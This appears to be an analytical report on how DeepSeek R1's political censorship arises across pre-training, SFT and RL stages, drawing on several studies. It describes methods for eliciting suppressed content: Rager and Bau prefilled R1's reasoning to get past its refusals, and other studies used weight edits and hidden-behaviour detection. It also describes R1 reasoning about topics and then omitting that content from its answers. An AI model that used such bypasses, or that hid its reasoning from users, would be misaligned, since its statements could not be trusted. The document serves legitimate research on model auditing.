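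DeepSeek says in a separate statement, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, that automatic filters remove "hate speech, pornography, violence, spam, or potential infringement". It says algorithms and human reviewers then look for statistical biases and try to reduce their effect on "the model's values". The statement also mentions data licensed from other companies, which the supplement does not list among the sources of V3-Base.

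Neither account mentions a political filter. They also leave out which websites DeepSeek crawled, what share of the text was Chinese, and how much the filters removed. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek credit for naming its processing methods but none for explaining how it applies them. A review of "values" could cover political values or only matters such as gender stereotypes.

TC260's corpus rules, already in place when DeepSeek released V3, banned blocked information from training data. If DeepSeek strictly followed the ban, V3-Base was trained on little foreign reporting about the 1989 killings. DeepSeek's public statements do not settle whether it followed the ban.

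### Official narrative, missing knowledge and refusal

Political selection of training text can add official accounts, remove other accounts, or do both. Adding and removing text affect a model differently. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, a curated collection meant to improve models' Chinese and keep their training data ideologically acceptable.

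When official accounts dominate the pre-training data, the model learns their wording. Given the opening of a Chinese article about June 1989, it might continue with "political disturbance", the government's usual term. It may also have learned about the killings from other documents, and a different opening, or the same one in English, could lead it to mention them.

When a filter has removed the other accounts of an event, the model has not learned them and cannot reproduce them. It would continue an article about the event vaguely, drift to another subject or invent details. It is hard to filter out all knowledge of a famous event from a corpus this large, especially one with so much English, because the filter would have to catch every history book, encyclopedia entry and passing mention. Complete ignorance is more plausible for an obscure event that only a few Chinese websites covered.

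Later changes to a model can also help distinguish missing knowledge from refusal. If someone edits a model's weights to stop it refusing, without training it on new facts, and it then describes the killings accurately, the facts were already in the weights. Retraining on new answers is less conclusive, because those answers may have supplied the facts.

Including official accounts in pre-training data, or leaving other accounts out, does not readily produce refusals. Pre-training trains a model to predict documents, and a document about Tiananmen or Xinjiang rarely consists of an apology for being unable to discuss the subject. A model trained on official accounts learns to give those accounts. Leaving accounts out makes the model less able to answer, but a language model that lacks a fact usually writes something anyway.

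The argument is weaker for template answers. State media repeat their phrases so often that models memorise them, as the completion tests show. Published transcripts of Foreign Ministry briefings also pair awkward questions with stock replies, so a base model can learn from ordinary web text to answer a question about Taiwan with a template. It would probably give that answer only some of the time, and only when the prompt resembles a briefing. So if a model gives the same paragraph however the user words the question, that is still evidence of SFT.

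### Refusals that a base model can learn from the web

According to the forum post *Base LLMs refuse too*, a group of base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 90 per cent for chat models. Both kinds refused 3 per cent of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, refusals in the base and chat versions depended on the same pattern of internal activity, which suggests that chat training strengthened something already present in the base models. The post reports a different result for LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT.

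The likely explanation is that newer corpora contain chatbot transcripts, as DeepSeek says its own does. The prompt matters too. Readers of *Base LLMs refuse too* noted that a base model tends to predict a refusal if the text calls the speaker an "assistant", because assistants often refuse harmful requests. A commenter also warned that the developers of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 had not trained their base models on unfiltered web text, so the refusals might come from material the companies had selected.

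This weakens the rule that a refusal must come from post-training, but less for political questions than for harmful requests. The transcripts DeepSeek mentions came from OpenAI's models, so training on them would have made V3-Base more likely to refuse help with a bomb than a question about 1989. To learn political refusals from the web, a base model would need to be trained on many transcripts of Chinese chatbots declining such questions. Such transcripts exist, partly because journalists like to quote them, but they must be rare compared with ordinary writing about the same events.

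A developer could also put refusals into the corpus on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used language models to turn harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a similar method reduced the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89 per cent to 2.92 per cent, and to 1.01 per cent in a second version, before any SFT. Neither paper was about politics, but the same technique would work with questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek says it used no synthetic data for V3-Base. If that is accurate, it rules out the technique for that model, but not for DeepSeek's later models or for other developers.

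Comparisons between models also suggest that refusals come from post-training. Pan and Xu found in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Chinese models refuse political questions substantially more often than models from elsewhere. Both groups are trained on Chinese web text, so this difference would be surprising if that text were enough to cause refusals.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a reference model to imitate another model's internal activity on everyday prompts, then measured how much the two still differed on each of 518 groups of prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference on politically sensitive Chinese topics was 4.3 or 5.0 standard deviations above that on ordinary prompts, depending on the measure. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 2024, it was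 only 1.8 or 0.9. When the researchers compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 in the same way, these topics did not stand out.

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the difference arose in post-training, but they do not conclude that the developers intended it. Their method measures internal activity before the model generates any text, so it cannot distinguish a refusal from a fluent official narrative.

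## DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1 stage by stage

DeepSeek has published enough about R1's training to rule out some stages as direct sources of its political controls. The company trained two reasoning models from V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1, which write out a reasoning trace before the final answer. It trained R1-Zero only on tasks with checkable answers, but also trained R1 on general conversation and safety. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* introduced both models in January 2025. DeepSeek later revised the preprint and gave data counts in the supplement to its *Nature* paper.

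### The order of training

The last column of the table gives the percentage of correct answers on Chinese SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions in Chinese.

| Training step | Starting model | Training material | Resulting model | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | None | Web pages and e-books | V3-Base | Not reported |
| RL only | V3-Base | Tasks with checkable answers | R1-Zero | 66.4 |
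| Cold-start SFT | V3-Base | Thousands of worked solutions | Dev1 | 58.8 |
| First RL stage | Dev1 | Checkable tasks, with a reward for keeping to one language | Dev2 | 64.2 |
| Main SFT stage | V3-Base | 804,745 examples, mostly mathematics and code | Dev3 | 66.9 |
| Final RL stage | Dev3 | Checkable tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness | R1 | 63.7 |

Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are checkpoints saved between the stages of R1's training. DeepSeek released the weights of V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1, but its list of released models does not include the Dev checkpoints.

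The main SFT stage started again from V3-Base, not from Dev2. *DeepSeek-R1* describes retraining V3-Base on the new data, and the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* names V3-Base as the starting model for both SFT stages. Secondary accounts sometimes get this wrong. For example, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says the main SFT stage continued from the RL checkpoint.

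DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from V3-Base in only two stages, main SFT and final RL. It did not reuse the weights from the cold start or the first RL stage. Those earlier stages influenced R1 only through the solutions that Dev2 wrote for main SFT, nearly all of them to technical problems. A political control in R1's weights almost certainly entered in pre-training, main SFT or final RL.

The cold start is an unlikely source of political content controls. DeepSeek collected several thousand reasoning prompts, had R1-Zero attempt each one several times, and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. V3 then rewrote the reasoning in a more natural style, and human annotators checked the results. The aim was mainly to make the reasoning readable, because R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English in the same solution. The first RL stage repeated R1-Zero's training with an added reward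 equal to the proportion of words in the target language.

### The main SFT data

The main SFT set contains 395,285 examples in mathematics, 211,129 in code, 10,124 in science and 10,395 in logic. The remaining 177,812 are general examples. They make up 22 per cent of the set but, because they are short, only about 6 per cent of its tokens.

For the technical examples, DeepSeek used Dev2 to generate several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. When no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek used V3 to compare it with a reference answer. Few political questions would fit this procedure.

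The general examples include creative writing, factual questions, role-play, translation and questions about the model's own identity. DeepSeek produced them with V3's data pipeline and reused "portions of the SFT dataset" from V3. For some tasks DeepSeek also had V3 write a reasoning trace, but it included no trace for simple messages such as "hello".

DeepSeek does not disclose how many examples it reused or whether any of them concerned politics. Stanford CRFM found that the company's disclosures do not fully explain how it acquired the data used to turn V3 into R1. CRFM also gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing its instructions to the people who create training data. Without those instructions, outsiders cannot tell how annotators were supposed to handle an answer about Taiwan, for example.

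A small experiment suggests that SFT can teach political templates with very few examples. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus questions about Taiwan paired with R1's censored answers. With 30 such questions, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science benchmarks barely fell.

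The 30 questions made up about 3 per cent of that training set. The same share of R1's set would be over 23,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues also trained on their data five times, compared with two or three times for R1, and used a far smaller model. Thirty examples might have had little effect among R1's 800,000, but a few thousand would be easy to hide among the 177,812 general ones.

### What each reward can teach

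DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 with the same RL method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, and a scorer gives them rewards r_1, …, r_G. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem and 4 of them are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct solutions more likely.

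All of R1-Zero's rewards came from fixed rules. Programs checked whether the final answer was right or the code passed its tests, and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. The prompts were problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Since these problems do not concern Taiwan's status, a refusal to discuss it could not receive a positive advantage.

The logic set includes multiple-choice questions from the web that DeepSeek calls "knowledge-intensive". If a few of these were about Chinese history, the model might have been rewarded for choosing the official answer. It could not have been rewarded for refusing, because that would mean choosing none of the options.

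RL on mathematics can still change political answers indirectly, because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. The penalty for drifting from a reference model limits such side effects only loosely, since DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model in training. But there is no obvious reason why learning mathematics would favour refusals over frank answers.

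A harmlessness reward can directly train a model to refuse. Suppose the model writes 16 responses to a question about detentions in Xinjiang, and 4 of them are refusals. If the scorer gives 1 to the refusals and 0 to the rest, the advantages are the same as in the mathematics example, but training now makes refusals more likely.

If none of the 16 answers is a refusal and all receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect. RL strengthens answers the model already writes at least occasionally. A harmlessness reward would therefore work much faster on a model that had already learned some refusals or templates in SFT.

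DeepSeek's *Nature* supplement lists 66,000 general prompts and 12,000 harmlessness questions for R1's final RL stage. It does not make clear whether the 66,000 include the 12,000, but either way harmlessness questions were about 7 or 8 per cent of all RL prompts. According to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the stage lasted 1,700 steps and used helpfulness and harmlessness rewards only in the last 400.

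In the revised preprint, DeepSeek describes training the harmlessness scorer on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, but the supplement describes a set of ranked answers. DeepSeek has not published its labelling guidelines, so it is unclear whether frank political answers counted as unsafe. The harmlessness scorer rated R1's whole response, including the reasoning trace, while the helpfulness scorer rated only the final summary.

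R1's helpfulness reward could also have favoured official narratives, even if DeepSeek never mentioned politics in its instructions. The supplement reproduces the prompt that DeepSeek gave to a language model for comparing two answers. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares both candidates with it and corrects any mistakes. If the judge's own answer is a template answer about Taiwan, the judge might treat a frank answer as inaccurate. DeepSeek used V3 as a judge elsewhere in the pipeline, and V3 does give template answers to some political questions.

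### The lower score on Chinese SimpleQA

DeepSeek has suggested that safety RL caused some of R1's refusals. R1 scored higher than V3 on the English version of SimpleQA (30.1 against 24.9) but lower on the Chinese version (63.7 against 68.0). The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the Chinese result mainly to R1's "tendency to refuse answering certain queries after safety RL", and says R1 could score over 70 per cent without it. The *Nature* supplement repeats the scores and much of the surrounding text but omits this explanation.

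The two percentages give a rough estimate of how often R1 refused. If R1 declined a share x of the questions and answered the rest with accuracy a, its score was a(1 − x) = 0.637. If it would have been equally accurate on the questions it declined, its score without refusals would be a. That score is above 0.70, so x is greater than 1 − 0.637/0.70, or 9 per cent.

The estimated refusal rate is surprisingly high for a benchmark of factual questions. R1 without the filter declined only 5.6 per cent of the 1,120 risky questions DeepSeek wrote to test safety. If the estimate is about right, R1 refused ordinary factual questions in Chinese more often than risky ones in Chinese and English. That would be easier to explain if R1 had learned to avoid certain topics than if it had learned to avoid harm in general.

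DeepSeek does not identify the questions R1 refused. Some may not have been political, since a model might also decline questions about living people or medicine. DeepSeek also does not explain how it arrived at "over 70%". It may have trained a version without the harmlessness reward or estimated the figure from the refusals.

The checkpoint scores fit DeepSeek's explanation but would be weak evidence without it. The score fell 3.2 points between Dev3 and R1, during the final RL stage. But R1-Zero and Dev1 differ by 7.6 points, although neither had any safety training. Both started from V3-Base, but R1-Zero went through large-scale RL, while Dev1 had only SFT on a few thousand worked solutions. Political refusals are not a plausible cause of that gap, so differences of several points can evidently have other causes.

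Dev3 had not yet gone through safety RL, but it scored 66.9. DeepSeek's figure of over 70 is therefore probably for a model whose final RL stage kept the other rewards and left out harmlessness.

DeepSeek had already trained Dev3 on the general SFT examples, including those reused from V3, but Dev3 still had the highest of the five scores in the table. This counts against the idea that SFT alone taught R1 to refuse a large share of factual questions in Chinese. It does not rule out SFT as the source of narrower controls, since few questions in a general factual benchmark are likely to concern the 1989 killings or the treatment of Uyghurs.

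DeepSeek had access to every checkpoint, so its statement is good evidence that safety RL increased refusals. The statement explains less about R1's other political answers, because R1 gives templates far more often than it openly refuses. In the prompt set that Naseh and colleagues built from R1's censored answers, 97.3 per cent of answers were templates and 2.7 per cent were refusals.

### Testing V3-Base and R1-Zero

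Testing R1-Zero would help separate the effects of pre-training from those of the later stages. If R1-Zero declined political questions, the most likely cause would be V3-Base's pre-training text, because nothing in R1-Zero's RL rewarded refusals. If R1-Zero answered questions that R1 declined, the likely cause of R1's refusals would be its main SFT or final RL stage. Anyone with enough hardware can run the comparison, since the weights of both models are public.

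Published political tests have focused on the finished models, R1 and V3. DeepSeek's supplement compares these models with V3-Base and R1-Zero on knowledge, mathematics and code, but gives safety results only for R1 and V3.

The closest evidence on the earlier models is informal or indirect. The China Media Project cites the technology commentator Kevin Xu's observation that V3 will discuss Tiananmen and Xi Jinping when run on a local computer. The China Media Project does not give the prompts or the number of attempts, and Xu was probably describing the chat model rather than V3-Base.

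Haselhorst and colleagues studied internal activity and found that politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked in the top 5 per cent of all prompt groups for an older DeepSeek base model. That model is about a hundredth the size of V3-Base, and the method cannot distinguish a refusal from an official narrative.

Refusals are hard to measure in V3-Base because a base model may follow a bare question with more questions instead of answering or refusing. Presenting the question as part of a conversation with an assistant helps, but V3-Base might then predict a refusal only because its training data contains similar transcripts.

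*On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) raises a related objection to reasoning tests, arguing that base models learn only to predict the next token, so researchers should not treat their output as an attempt to answer correctly.

R1-Zero is easier to question than V3-Base because its training template consists of a user's question followed by an assistant's reasoning and answer. But it scored only 46.6 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a length limit, compared with 58.6 for V3-Base and 83.3 for R1. A rambling reply about Taiwan might therefore result from a lack of training in conversation rather than from training to evade the question.

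Comparing probabilities would avoid some of these problems. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used next-token predictions to place base models and their chat versions on a scale of American partisanship. The base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 were mostly near the centre, while the chat versions were close to strong Democrats. The paper attributes the difference mainly to post-training. A base model could also be near the centre because it has no clear preference among the options, so its position is not necessarily evidence of balanced training text.

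The same approach could test V3-Base for official narratives and refusals separately. A researcher could give it the opening of a Chinese article about June 1989 and compare the probabilities of "massacre" and "political disturbance". For refusals, the researcher could calculate how likely an assistant in a transcript is to decline a question about Tiananmen, and do the same for a similar event elsewhere, such as the 1980 killings in Gwangju, South Korea. The comparison would help to separate a political control from a general reluctance to discuss violence:

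log P(refusal | Tiananmen question) − log P(refusal | Gwangju question)

A value well above zero, across many pairs of questions and several styles of transcript, would suggest that V3-Base had learned political refusals before any post-training. A value near zero would suggest that R1's refusals came from one of the two later stages, but would not show which one.

### How Naseh and colleagues compared R1 with V3

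R1 and the chat model V3 share a base model, so most differences between their political answers should come from post-training. Naseh and colleagues compared the two on 10,030 English-language prompts, but they had chosen these prompts because R1 censored them.

The researchers derived 96 categories of sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that were deleted from the Chinese internet and archived by the news organisation China Digital Times. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about these topics, and the researchers found many more in public collections of Reddit and Twitter posts.

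They next removed any prompt that GPT-4o, o3-mini-high or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe, in order to separate political control from ordinary safety training. This was necessary because OpenAI's o3-mini-high had declined about 83 per cent of an earlier public set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party, many of which asked for harmful help in a Chinese setting.

Finally, they gave R1 the remaining prompts and kept only those it censored. An answer counted as censored if R1 skipped its reasoning trace and gave a templated answer or a refusal. About 45 per cent of the final prompts came from Reddit, 45 per cent from Twitter and 10 per cent from GPT-4o.

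The researchers then gave all 10,030 prompts to V3, hosted on Microsoft's Azure. V3 gave template answers to 1,296 and refused 48, for a total of 1,344, or 13.4 per cent. Most of the refusals concerned Tiananmen.

R1's rate on this set is 100 per cent by construction, so the contrast with 13.4 per cent does not measure how much stricter R1 is. Suppose R1 and V3 each censored 3,000 prompts from a pool of 10,000, with only 402 in common. Each model would then censor 13.4 per cent of the prompts the other censored. The two would be equally strict, but whichever one the researchers used to select the prompts would appear far stricter.

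Other results in the paper suggest R1 really is the stricter model. To compare topics fairly, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories and kept all 2,880 regardless of how R1 answered. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90 per cent in 86. Rates were lower for the Dalai Lama (77 per cent), for smog and the death of Lei Yang in police custody (73 per cent), and for the Great Leap Forward (67 per cent).

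With only 30 questions per category, these rates are imprecise. A model that censors 90 per cent of questions on a topic would censor all 30 about once in 24 tries. But across the whole set, R1 clearly censored the great majority of questions.

The result is similar for the original questions from GPT-4o. About 1,030 of the 1,164 are in the final set, so R1 censored at least 88 per cent of them before any selection. Selection therefore had little effect on this part of the set, but it may have had a much larger effect on the Reddit and Twitter posts, which make up nine-tenths of the prompts. Running V3 on the 2,880 unselected questions would give a fairer comparison.

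The method for identifying censored answers also differed between the two models. For R1, a missing reasoning trace helped to identify them. V3 does not normally write a reasoning trace, so its answers were classified only by whether they read like a template and failed to address the question. This may have made it easier to miss an official narrative that V3 gave in its own words.

Another evaluation found a much smaller gap. When Perplexity, an American AI search company, released its own retrained version of R1, it reported in *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* that the original R1 censored about 85 per cent of sensitive questions and V3 about 73 per cent. Naseh and colleagues report 13.4 per cent for V3. The two V3 figures could differ because of the questions, the hosting or the definition of censorship. Both evaluations found R1 stricter than V3, but they don't reliably show how much stricter.

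### Why reused V3 data remains a possible source

R1 is less strict than V3 on general safety. In DeepSeek's own tests without the external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of the questions, compared with 17.6 per cent for V3, and declined 5.6 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent for V3. R1 also scored 35.0 on HarmBench, compared with 67.0 for V3.

If R1's final RL stage had made it more cautious about everything, R1 should have been stricter than V3 on these tests too. R1's political answers more likely come from training specifically on political topics, through SFT examples, reward labels or both. DeepSeek's in-house tests might not detect such training, because a polite template answer could count as safe.

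R1's controls could still come from V3's SFT data, even though V3 has a lower censorship rate. DeepSeek reused only portions of that data for R1, and political examples may have been more common in those portions than in the whole. V3's own RL may also have weakened the templates and refusals it learned in SFT, while R1's harmlessness reward may have strengthened them.

The wording of refusals is some evidence that R1 and V3 learned them from a shared source. One of R1's refusals in the paper by Naseh and colleagues is the same stock apology that Ablove and colleagues recorded from DeepSeek's hosted V3. Two models are unlikely to arrive at the same apology independently through RL. Either they learned it from the same SFT examples, or DeepSeek wrote it into separate examples for each model.

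Dev3 would be the best model for distinguishing the effects of SFT and RL. If Dev3 already gave template answers about Taiwan at nearly R1's rate, those answers would come from the main SFT stage or, less probably, from pre-training. If Dev3 gave them only occasionally, the final RL stage would account for most of R1's template answers. DeepSeek could run this test, and outside researchers could too if DeepSeek released the checkpoint.

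## Missing reasoning in R1's political answers

R1 normally writes a reasoning trace, often a long one, before its answer, but on many political questions it leaves the trace empty. Naseh and colleagues recorded an empty trace for all 10,030 prompts in their set. R1 nearly always gave a template answer to these prompts and occasionally refused.

R1 gave no reasoning, for example, when asked for the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, and replied that Taiwan has been an "inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times". When asked to discuss the significance of Tiananmen Square, it returned an empty trace and the stock apology. R1 refused 7.8 per cent of the questions that GPT-4o wrote, compared with 3.3 per cent of the Reddit posts and 1.0 per cent of the Twitter posts. GPT-4o's questions were the shortest, at about 21 tokens on average, so R1 may be more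 likely to refuse blunt questions.

Every trace in the set is empty because of how the researchers selected the prompts. The set excludes questions that R1 reasoned about at length before giving the official narrative, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of R1's political control takes the form of empty traces. R1's answers to the 2,880 unselected questions are better evidence that empty traces are common, if the researchers used the same definition of censorship there.

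DeepSeek's *Update README.md*, a change to the instructions published with the model, also warns that R1 models tend to skip reasoning on "certain queries" and that this can make them perform worse. It recommends making the model begin every response with reasoning. It does not mention politics or give examples of these queries.

### Answers after reasoning

Naseh and colleagues also led R1 to reason about the same 10,030 prompts before answering, and it then fully answered 97.86 per cent of them. Of the remaining 215 prompts, R1 refused 13 outright. For the other 202, it wrote out its reasoning but still ended with a refusal or a template answer.

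A full answer here may not be frank or accurate, since an official narrative in R1's own words could have counted as one. R1 might also have answered a few of the prompts on a second attempt without any intervention, but this can't explain much of the change because R1 censored most of the topics so consistently.

Reasoning does not have this effect in every model. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that turning reasoning on made no significant difference to the honesty of two Qwen3 models on censored topics. R1's templates may depend on the empty trace. If its training examples always paired templates with empty traces, R1 would have learned to give a template after an empty trace, but not after several paragraphs of reasoning about the question.

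The type of task also mattered. Naseh and colleagues had R1 summarise or translate 55 English Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects and GPT-4o's English translations of the deleted Chinese articles from which they had drawn their topics. They saw no censorship in either task. A simple keyword filter would probably have reacted to many of these texts, so the result suggests that R1's control responds to questions rather than to sensitive words. It is not evidence that R1 could state the facts without the text, since a model can translate an account of an event that was never in its training data.

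### The Bau Lab audit

*Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025), an audit from David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University, gave evidence that R1 had learned some of the facts. It was published on 31 January, within days of R1's release. Early users had found that DeepSeek answered questions about Tiananmen by offering to discuss mathematics and coding instead. Rager and Bau supplied the first words of R1's reasoning and let the model continue. R1 then described the students and workers, their demands for free speech and democratic government, the declaration of martial law and the army's use of force. It put the casualties in the thousands.

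With a different opening, R1 listed topics it should not mention. In English it named seven: the 1989 protests, Falun Gong, Uyghur separatists, and independence for Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang. In Chinese it gave broader categories, such as any misconduct by the Chinese government or the Communist Party. Rager and Bau call such lists "highly suggestive" but say they do not fully understand the causal connection between the lists and the model's behaviour.

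The text before each list attributes the restrictions to the model's "finetuning knowledge". That phrase probably came from the auditors rather than from R1 describing its own post-training. The same sentence precedes the lists in both languages, and Rager and Bau claim only that R1 supplied the topics. R1 might well have continued with the same list if the opening had mentioned "pre-training knowledge" instead.

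Even if R1 had produced the phrase unprompted, it would be weak evidence about training. Each training step changes the parameters without leaving a record that the model can access later. A model asked about its own training writes a plausible continuation, which may be based on articles about how companies train chatbots. News reports also list the subjects that Chinese chatbots avoid, so a model with no political controls might produce much the same seven topics. Giving the same opening to V3-Base or to an American model would test this. If they produced the same list, R1's list would reveal little about how DeepSeek trained it.

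### Searching for refused topics

A follow-up paper, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), compared what a model lists with what it refuses. It describes a program that collects topics the way a web crawler collects pages. Starting from the phrase "a sensitive topic", the program gets the model to list related topics and removes duplicates. The model then writes six requests about each new topic, and the program submits them as ordinary prompts. If the model refuses at least half, the program counts the topic as forbidden and uses it as a starting point for further searches.

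The researchers first tried the program on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published its safety training data. According to the paper's breakdown by category, the program found 30 of the 36 topics that Tulu had learned to refuse, though the abstract gives 31. Asking Tulu directly what it refuses revealed 28 and took fewer prompts.

Direct questions worked much less well on a DeepSeek model, where they missed the politically sensitive topics. The program found refusals on subjects including Taiwan, human rights and protests, but no such pattern in Llama-3.3-70B or Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper calls the DeepSeek model "DeepSeek-R1-70B", but it is a Llama model distilled from R1, so the findings may not apply to R1 itself.

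Rager and colleagues then examined 300 of this model's responses, half of them refusals. The reasoning trace was empty in 96 per cent of the refusals, but only 60 per cent of the responses with an empty trace were refusals. That means about 144 refusals and 96 other answers had no reasoning. Some of these other answers were harmless replies of three sentences or fewer, and some were longer statements of official Chinese positions. The 60 per cent figure understates how well an empty trace indicates political control, because it counts the official statements as false alarms.

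To test whether a missing trace causes refusals, the researchers also forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions. It refused only three, including one about types of tea. A missing trace therefore rarely causes a refusal on its own, and the topic must also play a part.

They report another sign of a causal effect, based on logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities for the next token. For each question, they subtracted the logit of "Okay" from that of "Sorry" at the start of the answer. The difference was 3.43 times as large with an empty trace as with normal reasoning, which they interpret as a greater tendency to refuse. This follows only if both differences are positive. If the model preferred "Okay" both times, as it might on harmless questions, a ratio above one would mean that the empty trace made "Sorry" even less likely relative to "Okay".

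According to the project's website, also called *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, the method finds only restrictions that a model can put into words. Rager and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't identify the source of a refusal. Without the training data, they can't rule out that a model generalised from other examples in a way its developer didn't intend.

### Reasoning that does not reach the answer

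R1 can also write a relevant trace and then leave its content out of the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested R1 for this in February and March 2025. They asked it, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive of deleted articles. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

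Twelve of the 646 topics produced neither reasoning nor an answer. Four led to the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight to a blank response. For each of the other 634, the reasoning contained at least one word from the topic, but in 72 cases (11 per cent) the answer contained none. Most of these cases involved criticism of the Chinese government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. They were most frequent for topics about the legal system, politics and history, and did not occur for technology or the environment.

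The researchers measured smaller omissions with a relevance score:

100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the trace)

If the trace used four words from the topic and the answer used one, the score would be 25. Scores were significantly lower for the sensitive topics than for the comparison topics. However, a synonym counts as an omission, and each of the two types of sensitive topic (specific events and general issues) had only ten comparison topics.

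To estimate how R1 would have answered without intervention, Qiu and colleagues gave each trace to V3 as a new prompt and looked for words that V3 used and R1 did not. On general issues, R1's answers often lacked "government", "leader" and "data". On specific events, they often lacked "fact" and "transparency", and "oversight" appeared less often. R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3 on general issues. Qiu and colleagues link these words to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

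This comparison is hard to interpret. R1 writes its trace and answer as one continuous text and does not pass the trace to V3. V3 also has its own political controls and a different style. When given R1's trace, V3 may have reviewed it instead of answering the original question. That would explain why the words most often missing from R1's answers include "comment", "dimension" and "objective", which are typical of a review and have little to do with Chinese politics.

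The researchers' measure of overall similarity has a separate problem. It weights each word by log[N / (1 + d)], where N is the number of texts and d is the number that contain the word. With only two texts, a word that appears in just one gets a weight of log(2/2), or zero. As printed, the formula would therefore exclude the words that appear in only one answer. The researchers may have used software with a slightly different formula.

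Qiu and colleagues also sent all their prompts through DeepSeek's own API, so the results could reflect the weights or any filters on the service. The four error messages clearly came from the service. The eight blank responses could have come from a filter or a technical fault. The 72 answers that dropped the topic are fluent, so they more likely came from the weights or hidden instructions than from a filter. Running the same topics on an independent host would help to separate the effects of the weights from those of DeepSeek's service.

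Qiu and colleagues found reasoning in almost every response, while Naseh and colleagues found it missing throughout. Selection explains this difference better than Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that the earlier paper tested distilled models. Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that produced an empty trace, and their main set of prompts came from R1. The use of Chinese probably did not cause the difference, because R1 censored 99.6 per cent of Naseh and colleagues' prompts after they were translated into Chinese.

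The software around the model could also have contributed to the missing reasoning. In *Update tokenizer_config.json*, erichartford asked a company that publishes compressed models to adopt DeepSeek's current conversation format for one of the distilled models, because the model often skipped reasoning without it. The company replied that its copy was out of date because DeepSeek had changed the format after release. Researchers running identical weights could therefore find very different numbers of empty traces, depending on the format they used. If DeepSeek's API used a format that made R1 begin reasoning, Qiu and colleagues would have seen few empty traces whatever the topic.

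### Which stage could produce an empty trace

R1 has given an account of the 1989 killings, so its silence about them cannot be because DeepSeek removed the facts from the pre-training text. This reasoning does not extend to every topic, since R1 may have invented details in its full answers about obscure events. The wording of its templates may also still come from official texts in the pre-training data. But missing knowledge would not explain why R1 stops reasoning, because a model that lacks a fact can still write a reasoning trace about it.

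The empty traces may simply come from SFT. DeepSeek reused examples from V3, which normally answers without a trace, and did not add reasoning to every general example. If a question about Taiwan and its template answer went into R1's SFT data without added reasoning, R1 would have learned to skip the trace and give the template, even if nobody at DeepSeek had decided to hide its reasoning about politics.

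Naseh and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment supports this explanation. As they added more censored examples about Taiwan, all without reasoning, their model also began to answer some biology, chemistry and physics questions without reasoning. Ten examples with template answers made it censor 82 per cent of the test questions about Taiwan, and ten with a fixed refusal made it censor 98.5 per cent. Cyberey and Evans (2025) also found in *Steering the CensorShip* that distilled models trained by SFT without RL skipped reasoning on 60 to 75 per cent of sensitive prompts, though Naseh and colleagues found almost no such cases in the same family of models.

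RL could also have favoured empty traces, because the harmlessness scorer scored the trace as well as the answer. A trace that mentioned the killings before reaching the official position might have scored worse than an empty one. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, so a templated answer to a political question in the safety set would not have been penalised for being unhelpful.

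Other rewards may have worked in the opposite direction. An empty trace may or may not have earned the reward for placing reasoning between the required markers. For the language reward, the share of target-language words in an empty trace is zero divided by zero, so the score depended on how DeepSeek's code handled that case. If the code returned 0, the model lost up to a full point by skipping the trace. If it returned 1, an empty trace scored as well as one written entirely in the target language.

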